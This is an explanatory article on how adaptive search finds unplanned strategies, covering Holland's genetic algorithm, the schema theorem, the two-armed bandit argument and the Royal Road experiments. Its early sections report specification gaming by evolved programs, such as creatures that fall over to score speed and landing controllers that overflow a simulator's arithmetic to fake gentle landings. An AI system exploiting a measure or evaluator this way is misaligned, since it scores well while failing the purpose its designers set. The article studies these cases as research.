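# How adaptive systems find strategies their designers did not specify, from Holland's genetic algorithms to present AI agents

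## What it means for a system to find its own strategy

An adaptive system changes its structure or behaviour in response to feedback on how well it performs. Designers of adaptive software usually supply a measure of success and a way of trying things, but leave the strategy open. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed one of the first general theories of this approach in the 1960s and 1970s. Its methods now include genetic algorithms that imitate breeding and natural selection, programs that learn from reward, and searches in which a language model generates candidate solutions. All of these methods have produced solutions that their designers had not planned.

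One example is the six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), which was meant to keep walking after it lost a leg or a motor. Before any damage occurred, the team ran a search in simulation for fast gaits of many types, classified by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. In one type, no foot ever touched the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team assumed such a gait was impossible, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

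The designers did not specify a gait, and the program neither required nor prohibited turning over. They did specify the robot's body, with its six legs and 18 motors, and the simulator in which it moved. They measured performance by how far the robot travelled in a set direction in five seconds. They used 36 numbers to control the swing and timing of the joints, and gave each number a 5% chance of jumping to a new value whenever the program copied the set.

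### The parts of a search

Each setting of the 36 numbers is a candidate, a complete proposal that the program can test. The search space is the set of all candidates that the designers' description allows. The description here is short, but it allows 21<sup>36</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>47</sup>, candidates, because each number can take 21 values. The program ran 40 million trials, enough to test about one candidate in every 10<sup>40</sup>.

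The fitness function is the rule for scoring each candidate, in this case by the distance covered. The evaluator is whatever computes the score, in this case the physics simulator and the code around it. If the simulator has a bug, the evaluator can compute a distance that no real robot could cover, even though the rule itself is unchanged. The two are easy to confuse because they agree when the evaluator works correctly.

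Searches of this kind keep a population, a set of candidates from which the program makes new ones. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe the population as a sample of the search space that starts out random and becomes increasingly biased towards high-scoring regions. The robot's program began with 400 random settings, then made new candidates by copying and altering those it had stored. It kept its population in a table with one place for each type of gait. A new candidate entered the table only if its place was empty or it outperformed the gait already there. By the end, the table held about 13,000 gaits.

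Reinforcement learning usually improves one learner instead of a population. The program acts, receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The reward serves the same purpose as the fitness function in an evolutionary search. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Since computer code is text, a language model can write candidate programs for a search, and with access to tools it can carry out tasks itself.

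The settings the designers allowed included the elbow gait, along with every other gait and all the settings that get the robot nowhere. The designers had defined the range of settings without examining most of them. Saying that a system found its own strategy means only that trial and selection, rather than the designers, picked the strategy. It does not imply that the program had intentions or insight.

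### How a fully written program can surprise its author

A search algorithm is a list of unambiguous instructions, but even a programmer who wrote every one of them may not be able to tell everything the program can do by reading them. Lehman and colleagues cite a result that they trace to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which is that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them.

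Turing's argument rules out a general method for predicting how every program will behave, but it does not show that any particular search is unpredictable. A search that stops after 40 million trials has a definite outcome, which anyone can find by running the trials. The difficulty is more practical, because no shorter way to find the outcome of this kind of search is known. Cully and colleagues took about two weeks on a multi-core computer to make one table of gaits, and every trial was a physics simulation of legs striking the ground. Someone trying to predict the result from the code would have to do much the same work by hand.

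The difficulty is greater because the code and the resulting motion are described at different levels. A person can know the exact amplitudes and phases in the code without suspecting that they will make the robot walk on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues connect this with emergence, the term in complex systems research for a phenomenon that arises from lower-level parts but that people understand best in more abstract terms.

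"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" defines surprise broadly, as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectation, whether the expectation came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Surprise in this sense depends on the experimenter as well as the program. Experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what a search will do, so the same run may surprise a newcomer but not a veteran. Readers who learn the outcome first are also poor judges of how surprising it was, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known.

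The same paper uses the standard research definition of creativity, in which a creative product is both original and effective. This definition does not require foresight or understanding, so natural selection can satisfy it. But "effective" is ambiguous. A candidate can be very effective at raising its score and useless for the job the score was meant to measure, so whether it counts as creative depends on which kind of effectiveness is meant.

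### What a collection of anecdotes can show

Researchers had long shared stories of this kind by word of mouth. To record them, the organizers of the collection sent a call to the mailing lists of digital evolution, the field that studies evolutionary processes in computers. They narrowed 90 submissions to 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. Lehman and colleagues published the collection, which has 53 authors, in the journal *Artificial Life* in May 2020.

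The main strength of these accounts is that they come from the people who ran the experiments. These people knew what they had expected, and in many cases they went back through the code or the simulation to find out what had happened. Some of the anecdotes also rest on published papers with full methods. The collection is hard to dismiss as evidence that unplanned solutions occur in many unrelated programs.

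The anecdotes collected in "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" cannot show how often evolving systems surprise their designers. Nobody counted the runs that gave the expected answer or nothing useful, and the organizers were choosing what they call a "greatest hits" selection. Publishing habits distort the picture in the opposite direction. Papers normally report the final, successful experiment and leave out the odd results that sent researchers back to repair their simulators. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common. They may well be right, but they are relying on practitioners' experience, not a measured rate. They suggest a survey of researchers as future work, and note that it too would depend on self-reports.

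### Valid solutions, bad measures and faulty evaluators

An unexpected high score can come about in three ways, and the differences matter because each calls for a different response from the designer.

The solution may be valid, meaning that it does what the designer wanted in a way the designer had not considered. The elbow gait is one example, and another comes from an experiment by Laura Grabowski and colleagues with digital organisms, small self-copying programs that had to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best ones to take one step too far and incur a small penalty. But one run produced an organism that had evolved a step counter, which let it stop exactly at the end and earn a perfect score.

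The solution may instead satisfy a badly chosen measure. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures, scoring them on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, since a long fall produces speed. The simulator worked correctly and the creatures scored well, but average speed did not capture what Sims meant by locomotion.

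A solution may also exploit a fault in the evaluator. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. His measure sensibly rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. The search almost immediately found programs with nearly perfect scores. These programs applied forces so large that the number representing them overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing.

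One way to tell a bad measure from a faulty evaluator is to imagine someone computing the score correctly by hand. Sims's falling towers would still score high, so he had to change what he rewarded, by letting each creature settle before the measurement began. Feldt's landings would lose their high scores, which means the aim can stay the same in a case like his and only the arithmetic needs correcting. Specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure in a way that misses its purpose, covers both cases.

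It is not always clear whether a search has exploited a bad measure or a faulty evaluator. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an established model of the forces between them, and the search placed all the atoms at a single point. The measure was bad if one regards the force model as the statement of the goal, but the evaluator was faulty if one regards the model as a tool for computing it. Judging a solution valid also requires knowing what the designer wanted, which is not recorded in the program.

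Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes into four groups. Three correspond roughly to the outcomes above, and the fourth holds results that resemble something in biology, whether or not the solution served its purpose.

### John Holland and the theory of adaptation

Holland (1929–2015) began working on adaptation before artificial intelligence was an established field. He studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he often saw Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. After MIT, Holland joined the small group at IBM that planned the company's first commercial computer, the 701. Engineers built the prototype by day, and Holland and his colleague Arthur Samuel used it at night. Holland tested it with simulated nerve networks based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of learning, and Samuel used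 it for a program that played checkers. Husbands recorded Holland's recollections in 2006 in *An Interview with John Holland*.

He then moved to the University of Michigan for graduate study, where the logician Arthur Burks drew him away from pure mathematics. His 1959 doctoral thesis, *Cycles in Logical Nets*, examined how feedback changes a network of logical elements. Forrest and Mitchell, both his former doctoral students, say the degree was arguably one of the first in computer science anywhere.

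By then Holland's interest had shifted to adaptation. Around 1955 or 1956, he had come across Ronald Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* in the mathematics library. The book showed him that biological adaptation could be studied mathematically, and because he already knew how to program, he saw that a computer could run that kind of mathematics. He told Husbands that colleagues usually objected that evolution is far too slow a way to solve problems. There was some evidence for this. Richard Friedberg had tried to evolve programs at IBM, and a later paper from Friedberg's group showed that the process was slower than random search. Holland thought the work was important and that he could see its flaw. Variation and selection alone were evidently not enough, and a theory would have to explain when they work.

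Holland set out a theory of adaptive systems in a 1962 paper, *Outline for a Logical Theory of Adaptive Systems*, and at length in his 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. The genetic algorithm came out of this work, but Forrest and Mitchell call it "only one offshoot" of a larger aim. Holland saw the same problem in genetics, economics, game theory and control theory, where populations of agents must keep drawing information from an uncertain, changing environment and use it to do better. Most researchers in these fields were then looking for stable equilibria, but Holland held that this kind of adaptation never reaches a final optimum and that a system in stable equilibrium was essentially dead. His later work turned to complex adaptive systems, which Holland (2006) describes in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* as systems of many components that adapt or learn as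 they interact.

Holland also thought that neglect of learning had held back early work on intelligent programs and encouraged the notion that programmers could put in all the expertise by hand. By about 1990 it was plain that the resulting expert systems were brittle, and interest in genetic algorithms rose sharply. Holland's *Genetic Algorithms*, an article in *Scientific American* in July 1992, presents natural selection as a way around specification, one of the greatest hurdles in software design. According to its subtitle, programs built this way can solve problems "even their creators do not fully understand".

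Holland proposed that a population discovers strategies by first finding useful parts, which he called building blocks, and then recombining them into better wholes. Forrest and Mitchell report that the most controversial part of his legacy is how far experiments or mathematics can show that adaptive systems follow the principles he proposed.

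## How a genetic algorithm searches, and what Holland's schema theorem says

Holland's idea that a population finds useful parts and recombines them belonged to a wider theory. His 1975 book first describes adaptive systems in general, in a few terms meant to cover all the fields that interested him. Structures are the things that change, such as the chromosomes of a species or the settings of a machine. Operators turn existing structures into new ones. A measure of performance expresses as a number how well each structure does in an environment. An adaptive plan is the procedure for choosing which operators to apply next, given the results so far.

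The plan starts with no information about its environment. Brownlee's *Clever Algorithms* lists the questions Holland asked about any such plan, including how much of its history a system keeps and how to compare plans. Holland wanted to compare plans across a range of environments, and the genetic algorithm was his candidate for one that does well in many of them. It represents structures as strings of symbols, changes them mainly through crossover and mutation, and keeps no record of the past except the current population.

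### The procedure

Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) describes a simple form of the algorithm in which every candidate is a string of ones and zeros. The designer decides how a string represents a solution and supplies a fitness function. The program then works as follows.

1. Generate a population of n random strings, each L bits long.
2. Compute the score of every string.
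3. Pick two parents at random, giving strings with higher scores a better chance. The same string may become a parent several times.
4. With probability p<sub>c</sub>, the crossover rate, cut both parents at the same randomly chosen point and swap the pieces after the cut, which makes two offspring. Otherwise, copy the parents unchanged.
5. Flip each bit of the offspring with a small probability p<sub>m</sub>, the mutation rate.
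6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are n offspring, replace the old population with them, and return to step 2.

One pass through steps 2 to 6 is a generation. A run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more, with a crossover rate of about 0.7 and a mutation rate of about 0.001.

A common way to carry out step 3 is roulette-wheel selection. Each string gets a slice of an imaginary wheel in proportion to its score, and the program spins the wheel once for every parent it needs. A string's expected number of copies is its score divided by the population's average score, so a string that scores twice the average gets two copies on average.

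Holland's version also had an operator called inversion, which reverses a section of the string. By the time Mitchell wrote, programmers rarely used it, and people applied the name "genetic algorithm" to methods very different from Holland's. The gait search by Cully and colleagues, for example, never combined parts of two parents, so a theory of crossover cannot explain the elbow gait.

### One generation by hand

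TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a teaching page from a high school in Virginia, starts with four strings of five bits. The fitness function squares each string's value as a binary number, so 01101, which is 13, scores 169. The four scores average 292.5.

| String | Value | Score | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 1.97 | 2 |
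| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 1.23 | 1 |

Selection alone produces no new strings; it has only dropped 01000 and doubled 11000. The next step in TJHSST's *Worksheet on a Simulation of a Genetic Algorithm* is crossover, which cuts two parent strings at the same position and swaps their ends. Crossing one copy of 11000 with 01101 after the fourth position gives 01100 and 11001. Crossing the other copy with 10011 after the second position joins 11 to 011 and 10 to 000, giving 11011 and 10000.

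The string 11011 stands for 27 and scores 729, more than any string in the original population. Its sibling 10000 scores 256, less than either parent. The four new strings average 438.5, about 50% more than the original four, although no step in the procedure refers to squares or binary numbers.

Mutation played no part in this generation, but the example shows why the algorithm needs it. The best possible string is 11111, and only 01101 has a 1 in the third position. In four spins of the wheel, that string has a 54% chance of never being selected. If that happened, every string in the population would have a 0 in the third position, and crossover could not put a 1 there. In Holland's design, mutation restores lost bits, a role Mitchell compares to an insurance policy.

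### Deriving the schema theorem

Holland wanted to predict which features of the strings would spread. He described features with schemas, templates that fix some positions of a string and leave the others free. An asterisk marks each free position, so `1****` matches all 16 five-bit strings that begin with 1, and `*10**` matches the eight that have 1 in the second position and 0 in the third. The schema theorem gives a lower bound on the expected number of strings in the next generation that match a given schema.

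The derivation starts with selection. Let m be the number of strings in the population that belong to a schema, f<sub>H</sub> their average score, and f<sub>avg</sub> the average score of the whole population. The expected number of copies of each string is its score divided by f<sub>avg</sub>. Adding this up over the m members gives m × f<sub>H</sub> / f<sub>avg</sub>, so on average a schema gains copies if f<sub>H</sub> is above f<sub>avg</sub> and loses them if it is below.

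Crossover can then break up a schema that selection has copied. The defining length d of a schema is the distance between its first and last fixed positions. A string of L bits has L − 1 places for a cut, and d of these lie between the outer fixed positions. The theorem assumes the worst case, in which every cut there destroys the schema. Crossover occurs with probability p<sub>c</sub>, so the schema survives with probability at least 1 − p<sub>c</sub> × d / (L − 1).

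Mutation depends on the order o, which is the number of fixed positions. Each fixed bit stays the same with probability 1 − p<sub>m</sub>, so all of them stay the same with probability (1 − p<sub>m</sub>)<sup>o</sup>. Multiplying the three parts gives the theorem, where m′ is the number of members in the next generation and E(m′) is its expected value:

E(m′) ≥ m × (f<sub>H</sub> / f<sub>avg</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>c</sub> × d / (L − 1)) × (1 − p<sub>m</sub>)<sup>o</sup>

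White (2018), in *An overview of schema theory*, calls the proof an exercise in elementary probability. Holland's original version of the theorem assumed a mutation rate of about zero, but the form above includes mutation in full.

The four strings from the example can serve as a test, with crossover certain (p<sub>c</sub> = 1) and no mutation (p<sub>m</sub> = 0). The last column of the table shows how many of the four offspring are members.

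| Schema | Members before | Average score | Expected after selection | Lower bound after crossover | Members after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1****` | 2 | 468.5 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3 |
| `*10**` | 2 | 320 | 2.19 | 1.64 | 2 |
| `01***` | 2 | 116.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 |
| `1***0` | 1 | 576 | 1.97 | 0 | 1 |

A schema with one fixed position has a defining length of zero, so crossover cannot break it, and `1****` keeps all the copies it gains from selection. The schemas `*10**` and `01***` each fix two neighbouring bits. Only one of the four possible cuts falls between those bits, so each schema keeps at least three quarters of its copies. In `1***0` the fixed bits are at opposite ends, so every cut separates them. The theorem therefore guarantees no copies of this schema, even though its only member in the population is the population's best string.

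### Why the theorem gives only a lower bound

The new population contained a member of `1***0`, the string 10000. It took its first bit from 10011 and its last from 11000. The cut separated the schema's two fixed bits in 11000, but 10011 also began with 1, so one offspring still matched the schema.

Whitley's *A Genetic Algorithm Tutorial* gives a sharper version of the theorem that accounts for mates already belonging to the schema. For `1***0`, it raises the minimum from 0 to 0.97. This version still leaves out gains, which occur when two parents outside a schema produce a member of it. The example is small enough to calculate the exact figure easily. Every cut separates the ends of the string, so an offspring's first and last bits always come from different parents. Under roulette-wheel selection, a parent has a 0.80 probability of starting with 1 and a 0.55 probability of ending in 0.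 Four offspring should therefore include 1.75 members of `1***0` on average. White describes later "exact" schema theorems that count gains as well as losses and so turn the inequality into an equation.

The losses depend on how the designer encoded the candidates and on the type of crossover. If the first and last bits had been adjacent, a cut could have broken the schema that joins them at only one point instead of four. Inversion was a way for the search itself to bring related bits together, though each bit needs a label to keep its meaning when it moves. As Whitley explains, two-point crossover treats the string as a ring, so its two ends are neighbours. Uniform crossover picks each bit from either parent at random, so distance along the string no longer matters. Without specifying a strategy, the designer's choices here influence which combinations of features are likely to stay together.

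If a schema stays above average by the same factor in every generation, its numbers multiply by that factor each time, apart from the losses. This growth is exponential, and many accounts read the theorem as guaranteeing it, but the factor rarely stays the same. In the example, members of `1****` at first score 1.60 times the average. In the next generation the ratio falls to 1.22, because most of the population now belongs to the schema, which raises the average.

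The scores of a schema's members also change as selection alters the sample, so the factor observed in one generation does not reliably predict later ones. White lists this among the standard criticisms of the theorem, along with the fact that it covers only one generation ahead. He argues that later work, much of it by the computer scientist Riccardo Poli, answers both criticisms with theorems that can be applied recursively. Those theorems are different and more demanding, and the simple inequality still cannot predict many generations ahead.

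### Implicit parallelism

A string of five bits belongs to 32 schemas, since each position can either keep its bit or become an asterisk. Of the 243 schemas of this length, 99 contain at least one of the four strings in the example. The program computes only four scores, but selection changes how many strings belong to each of these 99 schemas as though it had calculated an average score for each schema. Holland called this implicit parallelism. Forrest and Mitchell emphasize that a population has no mechanism for keeping statistics on its parts.

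Holland also argued that a population of n strings usefully processes on the order of n<sup>3</sup> schemas per generation. White says the argument requires strings of at least 64 bits and a population between 64 and about a million. Suppose a population has 64 random strings of 64 bits, and eight matching strings are enough to judge a schema. A schema with three fixed positions matches one possible string in eight, so on average eight strings in the population match it. There are 333,312 such schemas, more than 64<sup>3</sup>, or 262,144.

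These counts overstate how much information the algorithm gets. In the small example, 76 of the 99 schemas have only one member, so the "average" for each is just that string's score. In the larger population, 64 scores cannot provide 333,312 independent measurements. The same few scores enter all the averages, so a useless schema will look good if its members also happen to belong to a useful one. Implicit parallelism correctly describes how selection acts on many features at once, but it does not show that the estimate of each feature's value is accurate.

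### The building block hypothesis

A building block is a short schema with few fixed positions whose members score above average. According to the building block hypothesis, genetic algorithms succeed by combining such blocks into better solutions. The crossover that made 11011 combined two of them, `11***` from the parent 11000 and `***11` from the parent 10011. Both are short, and all strings that match them have average scores of 761.5 and 373 respectively, compared with 325.5 for all five-bit strings.

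The example illustrates the hypothesis but gives it little support. Flipping the third bit of 11000 produces 11100, which scores 784, so a single mutation could have done better than the crossover. When scoring is this simple, many changes raise the score, so a success does not show which kind of change the search depends on.

The schema theorem does not prove the building-block hypothesis either, which remains a conjecture about what happens over a whole run. Under the hypothesis, crossover builds the solution, but the theorem includes crossover only as a source of damage. Mitchell notes that the part of the theorem about selection holds for any subset of strings, whether or not a schema describes it. Selection would also increase the numbers of strings chosen at random if their scores happened to be above average. The spread of above-average schemas is therefore no evidence that good solutions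 are built from schemas.

Critics and defenders have sometimes argued about different claims. White separates the hypothesis from a much stronger "static" version, in which a population should always settle on whichever competing schema has the best average fitness over all possible strings. He thinks the static version is very probably false and cites experiments against it. He says the original is vague enough that some interpretations of it could be true, and he wants it restated mathematically so that it can be proved or refuted. This defence is fair, but a hypothesis too vague to refute explains little about why a particular search succeeded.

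The hypothesis suggests where genetic algorithms should struggle. Mitchell describes work from 1980 in which Bethke reasoned that a search that assembles short schemas would go wrong if those schemas were misleading. In the extreme case, every schema whose fixed bits are all ones beats its rivals on average, except that the best complete string is all zeros. Researchers call such problems deceptive because the schemas that score well lead the search away from the best string. Problems that suit building blocks test the hypothesis more directly, and the early results were awkward for it. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, starts from a case in which a simple hill climber had already beaten a genetic algorithm.

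### The two-armed bandit

Holland argued separately that it is sensible for good schemas to spread through the population. Any adaptive system has to divide its efforts between exploitation (using what has worked so far) and exploration (trying things that may turn out better). A population that only exploits can settle on a mediocre solution, but it has to exploit some of the time to benefit from what it finds.

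Holland modelled the choice as that of a gambler with N coins playing a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays more on average, but the gambler can find out which only by playing. Every payoff counts towards the total, including those from plays made to test the arms. Mitchell calls this on-line performance, as opposed to judging only the best result found.

Suppose the gambler ends up playing the worse-looking arm n times and the better-looking arm N − n times. Let D be the difference between the true average payoffs, and q the probability that appearances are wrong and the worse-looking arm is really the better one. If they are wrong, the gambler has lost D on each of the N − n plays of the other arm. If they are right, the loss is D on each of the n plays that went to testing. The total expected loss is:

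D × [q × (N − n) + (1 − q) × n]

More testing increases n but reduces q, and the best n balances the two effects. The probability of error falls roughly exponentially with the number of tests, so a gambler with far more coins needs relatively few more tests. Suppose q starts at one half and each extra test reduces it by about a tenth. The loss is then smallest with about 40 tests for 1,000 coins and about 110 for a million. In general, plays of the better-looking arm should increase exponentially with plays of the other.

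Holland's first approximation of q contained an error, which Dan Frantz corrected using the theory of large deviations, the branch of probability that deals with very unlikely outcomes. The correction changed the formula but kept the exponential relationship. Holland (1992) returned to the allocation of trials in a new final chapter of the second edition of *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, first published in 1975.

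Holland applied this result by treating each schema as an arm and each string as a play of every arm whose schema it matches. Selection gives an above-average schema an exponentially growing number of copies as long as its advantage lasts, which resembles the gambler's best policy. He concluded that a genetic algorithm divides its trials almost optimally among a vast number of schemas, without explicit calculation.

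### Objections to the bandit argument

Schemas share members, whereas a slot machine's arms pay out independently. John Grefenstette and James Baker showed a consequence of this overlap in 1989, using a function described by Mitchell. Strings that begin with 111 score 2, strings that begin with 0 score 1, and all others score 0. Over all possible strings, those beginning with 0 average 1 and those beginning with 1 average a half. If the algorithm worked like a gambler with two arms, it should come to favour the strings that begin with 0.

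In fact the strings that begin with 1 take over. With a very large random population and selection alone, their share first falls from a half to a third, as the strings that score 0 disappear. The survivors among them all begin with 111 and score 2, so over the next three generations the share rises to a half, two thirds and four fifths. Further trials no longer give information about strings that begin with 1 in general, because they test only those that begin with 111. The search has found the best strings, but the bandit model predicted the wrong outcome.

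Mitchell reports that Holland replied with a narrower claim. Schemas compete like the arms of a bandit only when they fix the same positions, as `0****` and `1****` do. Even then, the policy is close to optimal only if the population's scores are spread fairly evenly within the competing schemas. This condition excludes the counterexample, where one schema contains both the best strings and the worst. Mitchell considers it unclear how far the narrower claim describes real genetic algorithms.

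Another objection concerns the gambler's problem itself. In *Bandit problems and the exploration/exploitation tradeoff*, Macready and Wolpert (1998) set out to correct an error in the literature about bandits with Gaussian (bell-curve) payoffs and the supposed optimality of genetic algorithms for playing them. They took a Bayesian approach, in which the gambler starts with probabilities for what each arm might pay and updates them after every play. They derived the optimal strategy for one play and for two, and found conditions under which a greedy strategy, which never explores just to learn, is provably optimal.

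A gambler with one coin left at a two-armed slot machine has no use for new information and should choose the arm that looks better. With two coins left, it can be better to try the less promising arm first, because the result may change the next choice. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on how many plays remain and on what the gambler already believes. A schema's growth under selection depends instead on the scores in the current population, regardless of prior beliefs or how many generations remain.

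Holland's formula also fixes the amount of testing in advance. A gambler could follow it by playing each arm n times and then spending every remaining coin on the one that paid better. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, showed that strategies of this type are suboptimal for two arms with Gaussian payoffs, even if the gambler uses the results to decide when to stop testing. A gambler does better by staying ready to switch arms. Günter Rudolph, working from Holland's bandit model, compared tests of a fixed size with sequential tests, which can stop after any result if the evidence is sufficient. The sequential tests performed up to four times better.

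A fourfold improvement is large, but it does not change the general form of Holland's answer. The gambler should still favour the better-looking arm more and more heavily, and having more coins still calls for only a little more testing. A genetic algorithm shifts its trials in a reasonable direction, but the claim of optimality fails because the bandit argument does not show that it does so at the best possible rate. The schema theorem is unaffected, since its proof does not use the bandit argument.

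Most designers also probably do not share the gambler's goal. Cully and colleagues wanted good gaits at the end of the search, and a simulated robot that fell over along the way wasted only computing time. In most of the applications that Mitchell reviews, the user likewise wants one good solution within a reasonable time. In the working-paper version of their study, Macready and Wolpert (1996) offered a different bandit model that they considered more directly applicable to optimization. Holland's criterion suits a system that has to perform while it learns, such as a controller that adjusts a machine already in use, because every bad trial harms the system's performance.

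## Does recombining building blocks explain the discoveries?

If genetic algorithms succeed by joining short, high-scoring parts, they should do very well on a problem whose solution consists entirely of such parts. Holland and two of his former students built problems of this kind in the early 1990s, and the results surprised them.

### The Royal Road experiments

In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) expected building blocks to provide an easy route to the best string, so they called their test functions "Royal Road" functions. The simplest, R1, divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight neighbouring bits and gives 8 points for each block that contains only ones. A block with seven ones earns nothing. The best string is 64 ones, which scores 64.

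The team's first experiments used a version that gave extra points for completing neighbouring pairs of blocks, each half of the string and the whole string, for a maximum score of 256. The population had 128 strings. Each pair of parents had a 0.7 probability of crossover, with a single cut, and each bit had a 0.005 probability of mutation. Selection used sigma scaling, which bases a string's expected number of offspring on how many standard deviations its score is above or below the average. The team capped the expected number of offspring at 1.5.

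Over 50 runs, the algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string, compared with 1,022 without crossover. The team also ran a hill climber, a search that repeatedly makes small changes to one string and keeps the improvements. In 256,000 evaluations, the equivalent of 2,000 generations, it never scored above 38% of the maximum.

These results fitted the building block hypothesis. The team then removed the extra points for pairs and halves, expecting the search to slow down without these intermediate rewards. Instead, the average fell to 427 generations, which did not fit the hypothesis.

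Mitchell and colleagues later compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers on R1 itself, across 200 runs. They counted evaluations because computing scores takes most of the time in almost all applications. Mitchell and Forrest's *Fitness Landscapes* describes the three hill climbers, which differ in how they pick a bit to change and when they accept the result.

| Search | Procedure | Mean evaluations to find the best string |
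|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Selection, single-point crossover and mutation | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | Try every single-bit change and keep the one that raises the score most; if none does, restart from a random string | Not found in 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | Try bits from left to right and keep the first change that raises the score; if none does, restart | Not found in 256,000 |
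| Random-mutation hill climbing | Flip one random bit and keep the result if the score is equal or higher | 6,179 |

The simplest procedure of the four was about ten times faster than the genetic algorithm, on a function designed to suit the genetic algorithm.

### Why random-mutation hill climbing won

Random-mutation hill climbing won because it accepts changes that leave the score the same. Unfinished blocks add nothing to the score in R1, so most single-bit changes have no effect on it. About 78% of random strings have no block with exactly seven ones, so no single change can improve them. The other two hill climbers abandon such a string at once. They can reach 64 ones through improvements alone only if they start with at least seven ones in every block, and only about one random string in 430 billion meets that condition.

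Random-mutation hill climbing moves among strings of equal score until it completes a block. It then keeps the block, because any change inside it would lower the score. Completing a single block takes 301.2 evaluations on average. When there are eight blocks, the first takes about as long, because every flip falls in some unfinished block. Once seven blocks are complete, seven out of eight flips fall in finished blocks and are rejected, so the last block takes eight times as long as the first. Adding up the eight waits gives 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or 6,549 evaluations, which is close to the measured average.

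### Hitchhiking

Hitchhiking partly explains why the genetic algorithm was slow. Useless bits spread through a population because they are on the same string as useful ones. In the version of the function with extra points, a string that completes the first two blocks scores 32, while a string with one complete block elsewhere scores 8. Selection favours the string with two blocks, and its descendants can fill a population of 128 in about a dozen generations, even with the cap of 1.5 offspring.

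Each copy includes the zeros in the string's other six blocks. As these zeros spread, strings that had completed other blocks die out. If nearly all the remaining parents have zeros in the same places, crossover cannot put ones there, and the search has to wait for mutation to rebuild the lost blocks. Zeros next to a completed block are the hardest to remove, because a crossover cut rarely separates them from it.

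Mitchell and colleagues observed this by plotting the share of the population that had each block. In a typical run, the first completed pair spread quickly while one or more of the other blocks became rarer and sometimes disappeared. Hitchhiking also explains why removing the extra points helped. A pair then scored only 16, so strings with a completed pair displaced fewer of the others.

The team also tried to measure whether it took longer for blocks to appear or for crossover to join them. The hypothesis predicts that joining is quick. The team first found that two neighbouring blocks took 179 generations on average to combine. When they counted only blocks that had lasted at least ten generations, the average fell to 118. They considered the results inconclusive, because blocks often vanished soon after they appeared and mutation sometimes created a block and a pair at the same moment.

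### An idealized genetic algorithm

Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealized genetic algorithm to find out how fast recombination could be. The algorithm starts with a list of the eight blocks, keeps a single saved string, and generates a new random string for every evaluation. Whenever a new string contains a block that the saved string lacks, the algorithm immediately crosses that block into the saved string. The algorithm is useless in practice, because anyone with the list would already know the answer, but it gives a lower limit on the time a genetic algorithm would need.

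A random string contains any given block with probability 1/256, so finding all eight takes about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or 696 evaluations. This is roughly nine times faster than random-mutation hill climbing and 88 times faster than the real genetic algorithm, because each new random string independently samples all eight blocks at once, while a single flip changes only one.

A real genetic algorithm can approach this speed only under certain conditions. The population must be large enough, selection slow enough and mutation frequent enough to prevent any position from settling on one value throughout the population. Selection must still be strong enough to keep the blocks already found. Crossover must join blocks quickly compared with the time it takes to discover them. The string also needs many blocks, because the ideal speed-up is roughly proportional to their number. Some of these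 conditions conflict. For example, more mutation maintains variety but also breaks finished blocks.

The team looked for a better balance with R4, a function with 16 blocks in 128 bits, and a population of 500. The base score was 1. Completing a block, a neighbouring pair and a group of four each added only 0.2, so no string could score far above the others. In 37 runs, the genetic algorithm completed pairs and groups of four much sooner than random-mutation hill climbing, and it completed groups of four about twice as often. Neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations.

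These preliminary results support the team's analysis, but R4 also removed an advantage the hill climber had on R1, where every new block raises the score. On R4, a second block raises the score only if it completes a pair, so a hill climber that accepts equal scores can easily lose one that doesn't. Part of the genetic algorithm's lead may therefore come from R4 being harder for the hill climber.

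### Deceptive problems

R1 was difficult even though all its high-scoring parts belong to the best string. In a deceptive problem, the high-scoring parts belong to a worse string. Suppose a three-bit string scores 8 if it is 000, 7 if it is 111, 5 if it has two ones and 1 if it has a single one.

| Fixed bits | All zeros | Average score | All ones | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `0**` | 3.75 | `1**` | 4.5 |
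| 2 | `00*` | 4.5 | `11*` | 6 |
| 3 | `000` | 8 | `111` | 7 |

The ones do better in every comparison except the last, whichever positions are fixed. A search that assembles the best short schemas will therefore end up with 111. With only three bits, a random population would probably contain 000 anyway. Deception matters more in long strings made of many such groups, where the best string is too rare to appear by chance.

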